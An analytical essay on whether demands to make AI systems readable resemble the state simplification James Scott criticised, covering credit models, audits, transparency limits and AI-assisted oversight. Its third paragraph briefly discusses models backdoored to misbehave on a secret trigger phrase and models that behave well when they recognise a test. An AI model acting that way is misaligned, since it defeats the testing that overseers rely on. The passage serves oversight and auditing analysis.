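Testing is best at finding faults that are common, appear quickly and occur in conditions the tester can reproduce. For example, a bank can measure a credit model's error rate and the difference in approval rates between groups. If the damage from each fault is small and reversible, the bank can also keep testing in live use by watching results and correcting the model. In such cases, requiring readable workings adds little and may reduce accuracy.

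The pneumonia model wrongly treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, and an accuracy test would have missed the error. A randomized trial might have exposed it, but only by sending some patients with asthma home. Someone who could read the rule could find the error without a trial.

Testing can be unable to find deliberately hidden behaviour. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases (50,000⁵), far too many to try. An auditor who can examine the training data or the model's parameters has a better chance, as the teams searching for a concealed goal in Anthropic's exercise did. The same applies when a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, or when a disaster is too severe to stage realistically.

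An overseer may need to see how a system works inside but be unable to, because interpretability methods give only a partial picture of the largest models. The remaining option is to limit what the system can do. If a bank can't establish by testing or inspection that an agent will never send money to a fraudster, it can cap each payment at €500 and the day's total at €10,000. The caps make the agent less useful, but the bank knows the most it can lose in a day without having to understand why the agent might fail.

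## Is an AI model like the forests and villages that states simplified?

A bank can cap an AI agent's payments without simplifying the agent. But a rule that requires the bank to make the agent readable may change how the agent works, and some critics compare such rules to the planting of the spruce forests. *Seeing Like a System* (2026), a working paper on robotics, makes the comparison most directly, arguing that demands for auditability and predictability favour simplified models over machines that respond to their surroundings.

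The comparison between AI models and the forests and villages that states simplified depends on four claims: a trained model contains a useful order that nobody can write down, making the model readable damages that order, the damage is hard to undo, and the regulator is much stronger than those it regulates.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

A neural network does resemble an old forest in that both depend on many parts acting together. Nobody chose any single parameter of the network or planned the dead wood and undergrowth that renewed the forest's soil.

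Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and offers a proof by contradiction. If people could explain a language model completely, a set of readable rules would describe what it does with every input. These rules would form an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist.

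Cheng uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed a moment earlier. Cheng concludes that nobody could write this skill down, even in a very long manual, because every adjustment depends on all the others.

The proof has a gap, because the reason expert systems were weak doesn't apply to a complete set of rules taken from a language model. Engineers could only build expert systems from what specialists managed to tell them. A complete set of rules would, by definition, do everything the model does, though it might be far too long to read. Interdependence isn't always an obstacle, since physicists can use a short equation to describe how planets all pull on one another. People can also understand how some useful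 abilities work, such as a small model's method of closing a quotation. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are worth having, especially of a model's most dangerous blind spots. Such explanations are also closer to what regulators ask for.

### Is that skill metis?

Scott's metis belonged to people. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, distinguishes familiarity with a particular system, such as an engineer's sense of which server tends to fail, from knowledge that exists only in dealings between people. Li's example of the second kind is an oncologist treating a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The doctor must judge whether the daughter's insistence reflects the patient's wishes or her own grief. Li thinks that machines can gradually learn the engineer's kind of knowledge, but that writing down the doctor's kind destroys it. On this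 view, an AI system that plans the treatment is more like the state's scheme than the village.

Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge to argue that language models can have it. A model might close quotations correctly because it memorised thousands of cases, or because one internal structure handles them all. It would have tacit knowledge of the rule only in the second case. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that Davies himself denied that neural networks have such knowledge. Even if Budding is right, her argument does little to support the comparison with forests, because researchers may be able to find the structure without damaging it.

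*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* also reports Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by talking in small groups of experts, which language models can't currently join. A village was this sort of community. Its members could argue about a method and change it, and they went hungry if they got it wrong. Their methods had usually survived many bad years.

A model may be only a few months old, and its training rewarded it for fitting past data. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of safety had also learned something nobody wrote down. A model that nobody can explain can have learned an error as easily as a skill, so its opacity is no evidence that it has learned anything special. Ten years of good results in varied conditions would be much better evidence.

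Tanzania's farmers also had a right to their homes, regardless of how much they knew about farming. If, as is usually assumed, a model has no interests of its own, changing it harms only the company that owns it and the people who rely on it.

### A forest that can be restored from a copy

A bank can save its old model, run a readable replacement beside it on the same applications, and switch back if the replacement does worse. The German foresters had to wait decades to see their result, and they could not simply restore the old soil.

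The economists Arrow and Fisher, whom Li cites, showed in 1974 that it is valuable to keep a choice open when more information is on its way. Suppose a readable model is equally likely to gain a bank €4 million or lose it €3 million, and a short, cheap trial will show which. If the bank has to commit itself now, it can expect

½ × 4 − ½ × 3 = €0.5 million.

If it can return to the old model after a bad trial, it can expect

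½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = €2 million.

The saved copy is therefore worth €1.5 million to the bank, and storing it costs almost nothing.

Li draws a less comforting lesson from the same work. A decision made on a screen can have permanent effects, as when a judge passes sentence or a doctor starts chemotherapy. Restoring an earlier version of a credit model doesn't give an applicant the house she failed to buy. It also doesn't bring back the loan officers who used to catch the model's mistakes, if the bank has dismissed them.

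### Is the company a village?

Of Scott's four conditions, a society too weak to resist is the hardest to find when the regulated party is a large AI company. Such a company can lobby against a rule, challenge it in court or pay the fine. The law professor Frank Pasquale notes in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that a $22.5 million fine, which a US regulator described as a record, equaled about four hours of Google's revenue.

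Pasquale compares the relationship between the public and firms such as banks, search engines and credit bureaus to a one-way mirror. These firms collect details of people's lives and turn them into scores, while the law protects their methods as trade secrets. They can lock information away, require employees to keep it secret, or bury it, for instance by answering an investigator with 30 million pages. Pasquale calls the result opacity, which he defines as incomprehensibility that someone could remedy.

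A well-known argument against regulation draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and what things are worth is spread across millions of minds, so no central planner can gather it. Scott's defence of metis, or practical knowledge, is similar. Pasquale responds by asking whether businesses deliberately encourage some of this ignorance, because regulators can't act on what they don't know. He also applies Hayek's argument to large firms, whose head offices can lack local knowledge just as central planners do. Drawing on the finance scholar Amar Bhidé, he argues that a loan officer in Phoenix would recognise a doubtful local mortgage application more easily than a manager several hundred miles away.

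Pasquale wants more than disclosure, because firms can respond to disclosure rules by making their business more complicated. He suggests that some transactions too complex to explain to outsiders should perhaps not be allowed. Taken literally, that principle would ban large language models. His argument is stronger for things a company knows and withholds, such as its test results or the goal it set for a model, than for parameters that the company can't interpret either.

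A rule may also reach developers much weaker than Google, such as a small vendor or volunteers who give their model away. Inspecting a powerful company can also expose people who have no power over it. A chatbot's logs contain users' questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an authority that obtains the logs to supervise the company can read those questions too.

### Who is simplifying whom?

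The refused loan applicant is already in the villager's position, because the bank knows the applicant only as a few dozen numbers. Several writers therefore apply Scott's warning to AI systems instead of to the regulators who want to make those systems legible.

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organise social and economic life "high-tech modernism". They think it comes from the same impulse to classify and control as Scott's high modernism, but that its categories are much harder to see. Until the 1970s, US lenders routinely used race, sex and marital status to judge borrowers. They also refused loans in poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining that anyone could see on a map. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores. Machine learning later added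 subtler signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

People in a redlined neighbourhood could recognise a common grievance and organise, but people whose phone batteries tend to run low don't know that a lender has grouped them together. Farrell and Fourcade build here on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that people who know how an institution has classified them may accept the label, reject it or try to change it. A machine-learning system can sort people, record how they react and sort them again without their knowing.

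In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that software now performs the simplifications Scott described, faster and in far more places. A delivery app reduces a restaurant to a menu, so a "ghost kitchen" can sell from a menu without having a restaurant. People adapt to these simplifications, as French peasants adapted to the tax on windows. Some Amazon drivers, for example, have hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's system. Scott's officials read their own maps, but Schneier and Raghavan point out that machines can now produce the simplified picture and act on it without the person in charge understanding either the picture or the action.

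Neither essay measures how much harder it has become to contest a decision, and redlining lasted for decades even though it was visible. Farrell and Fourcade also concede that machine learning discards much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 groups. Scott's planners knew too little about people, whereas a modern lender may know a great deal about a borrower and tell them nothing. Janeway's reply to Farrell and Fourcade, *High-Tech Modernism* (2023), adds that their idea seems designed for advanced and fairly liberal economies and should take more account of the limits of machine learning.

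The reversal argument supports some legibility mandates better than others. Telling the applicant about the model, explaining the refusal and letting her appeal would all give her back some of the influence that Farrell and Fourcade describe. Requiring a simpler model might do the opposite. A scorecard with eight yes-or-no questions can distinguish only 2⁸ = 256 kinds of applicant. If ten million people apply, each group averages about 39,000 people, who all get the same score. A model with 50 inputs is more likely to detect that someone's circumstances are unusual, although it may give her a lower score because of them.

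### What seeing inside leaves out

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten reasons why people who can see into a system may still be unable to understand and govern it. Many supporters of transparency assume that seeing into a system is enough to do both.

| Limit of transparency | Example or reason |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the power to act on what they see | Data brokers have so far withstood calls for openness |
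| Openness can do harm | Secrecy protected people who helped slaves escape in the United States |
| Disclosure can conceal | An organization can release so much that nobody finds the important page |
| It can look like a choice between everything and nothing | Edward Snowden let journalists select which secret files to publish |
| It leaves the work to individuals | They have to find, interpret and compare the information |
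| It may not create trust | Leonardo da Vinci withheld his submarine designs because he distrusted his readers |
| Professionals guard their expertise | They may stage openness to protect their authority |
| Seeing differs from understanding | People often learn how a complex system behaves by experimenting with it |
| The builders may not understand the system | Google's engineers could not say exactly why its photo app labelled Black people as gorillas |
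| Systems change | Published code may not describe next month's version |

Some of these faults come from bad disclosure, and a better rule could correct them by giving auditors legal powers to act on what they see and by requiring companies to report each new version. More generally, Ananny and Crawford advise looking across a system as well as inside it, because a system includes people, data and procedures as well as code. A loan refusal might come from the model, from a mistake in the credit file, or from a manager who raised the pass mark last week. Someone who examined only the model would miss the last two causes.

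Someone also has to examine the information critically. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to challenge it. New York's hiring law lacked such an audience, and the responsible department overlooked most of the potential problems in the audits it reviewed.

### Could AI do the reading?

States simplified forests and villages partly because officials couldn't read everything. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make reading so much easier that overseers would no longer need to force complicated institutions to be simple. Caputo writes about US government agencies and uses the word "scrutability" for how easily outsiders can understand them, which is roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility.

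One of Caputo's examples is a recent limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency received 700,000 public comments. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them. A language model could group the comments by objection and count identical form letters as a sign of public concern rather than as separate evidence. It could also answer citizens' questions with links to the official record, or tell someone refused a disability benefit which medical evidence was missing.

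In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about institutions that depend on numbers. A hospital tracks lengths of stay and readmissions because nobody has time to read thousands of patients' own accounts of their recovery. Language models could process at least some of those accounts without first forcing them into standard categories. China's gazetteers also described places in their own terms, but scholars needed years to produce them.

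A bank examiner could use AI in the same way. She could have a language model search the full decision log for applicants with similar finances but different results. The bank could keep the log in its existing format and wouldn't have to change its credit model. If the search went wrong, it would mislead the examiner, but it wouldn't damage the credit model the way replanting can damage a forest.

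She could still be badly misled. Caputo warns that language models invent facts and that people tend to trust automated results. AI can also present a political choice as a technical finding, which Caputo calls "values laundering". Schneier and Raghavan's worry applies here too, because an examiner may receive a clear summary of records that no person has read. If the bank and the examiner use the same language model, the model may miss its own mistakes. Her staff could compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the originals. If they found no serious errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the summaries had any.

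Legibility mandates would still be necessary with AI readers, because those readers need something to read. Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use, and to follow a public procedure when an update effectively changes a rule. Language models are also much better at reading documents than at interpreting another model's parameters. Caputo treats directly verifying an AI system's reasoning as more speculative.

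### What decides whether the comparison holds

The comparison can fit one AI rule but not another. One rule might make a bank replace its credit model with a scorecard, and another might make an AI company show auditors its incident records. A third might let hospital nurses overrule an AI system that warns of patients at risk, but require them to choose a reason from a fixed list.

| | Bank's scorecard | AI company's records | Hospital's list of reasons |
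|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule change the thing it describes? | Yes, it replaces the model | Only slightly, if staff start to write less down | Probably, because nurses may avoid decisions that the list doesn't cover |
| Does it threaten proven skill that nobody can write down? | Possibly, but the bank can measure the loss | No | Yes |
| Can those affected resist? | The bank can, but most applicants can't | Yes | Not easily |
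| Can the old arrangement return? | Yes, though past refusals stand | Yes | Only slowly, if experienced nurses leave |
| Can a critical reader use the result? | Yes | Yes, if the auditors are independent and skilled | Only partly, because the list leaves out some real reasons |

The hospital's rule comes closest to Scott's cases, although it leaves the AI system unchanged. A nurse like the one in Nguyen's argument may find no suitable reason on the list and accept the system's verdict. The hospital's records would then show that nurses increasingly agree with the AI.
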